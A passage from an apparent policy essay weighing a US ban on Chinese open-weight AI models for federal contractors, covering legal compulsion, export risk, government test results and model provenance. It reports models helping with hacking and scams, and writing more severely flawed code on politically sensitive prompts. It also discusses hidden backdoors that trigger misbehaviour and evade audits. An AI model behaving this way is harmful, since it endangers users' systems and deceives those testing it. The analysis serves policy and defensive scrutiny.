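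Legal compulsion is a more serious concern. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese developers to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work, as War on the Rocks notes. In 2024 the US Commerce Department acted on a similar concern when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. But antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, which the state could exploit at any time. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it, so the Chinese state would have to interfere before the developer published the model, or in a later version.

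The supply risk is also smaller for downloaded models than for telephone equipment that needs parts and repairs. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that China was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, a company would keep the models it had already downloaded but miss later improvements. Any supplier can stop publishing, but Chinese origin adds to the risk because the Chinese government could stop every Chinese supplier at once, including the alternatives a customer would otherwise turn to.

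The strongest evidence about particular models comes from tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A contractor writing government software has good reason to avoid such a model, but a rule that covers only Chinese models would still allow an American or French model with the same flaws, which would be just as unsuitable.

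A model's hacking ability is a weak reason for this particular ban. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cite attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a DeepSeek model. Barring an American contractor from using that model to summarise documents would not have prevented those attacks.

### Is testing enough?

The main objection to the ban is that officials can test claims about a model but must take claims about its origin partly on trust. A Just Security article argues that the government should test every model, American or foreign, open or closed, to the same standard and base restrictions on the results. A ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year, and predicts that no current Chinese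 model would come close to passing.

The best reply comes from Senator Tom Cotton, who wrote in a letter that Chinese models may contain backdoors (hidden instructions that make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger) and that audits offer only limited assurance (Semafor, *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*). Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, was unconvinced by a similar point in the House report and called its account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". AI systems from any country might have flaws that are hard to detect.

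Uren is right that hidden flaws are not uniquely Chinese, but origin can still affect how likely they are. Suppose that 2% of models from developers under state pressure have a backdoor, compared with 0.1% of other models, and that tests find half of all backdoors. Among models that pass, about 1% of the first group and 0.05% of the second still have one. Testing makes both groups safer, but models in the first are still about twenty times as likely to have a backdoor. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example shows only that origin can still matter when testing is imperfect.

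So the objection goes slightly too far. Officials can't confirm legal compulsion by testing a model, but they can examine the law, the company's owners and its links to the security services, and they could publish much of that evidence. However, they can't reliably measure how often pressure leads to sabotage, and the less they know, the more the ban depends on the harm a single backdoor could do. A 1% chance of sabotage might be unacceptable in software that controls a power grid but tolerable in a tool that summarises public documents for a federal contractor. The infrastructure recommendation, which covers only sensitive functions, is therefore easier to justify than the one on all federal contract work. In July the House Homeland Security Committee published a letter in which the chairs themselves called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

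A procurement rule could instead ignore nationality. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to pass a safety review before getting government contracts. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the rule would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would treat American and Chinese developers above those thresholds alike. But it could miss a Chinese model that a contractor downloaded for free, because the developer would not be applying for a contract and might be too small to need a review. A better version would require a review of the model a contractor uses, whoever made it.

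A ban based on origin also has to define a Chinese model. Anysphere, an American company, built its coding model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Defining origin by each company's share of the training compute would not be enough, since a backdoor in the base model might survive extensive further training. If the ban covers every model with a Chinese base, contractors will have to find out which models their software suppliers built on. The House report warns that companies can rename a model and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Contractors could comply only if suppliers had to identify the base of every model, including American ones.
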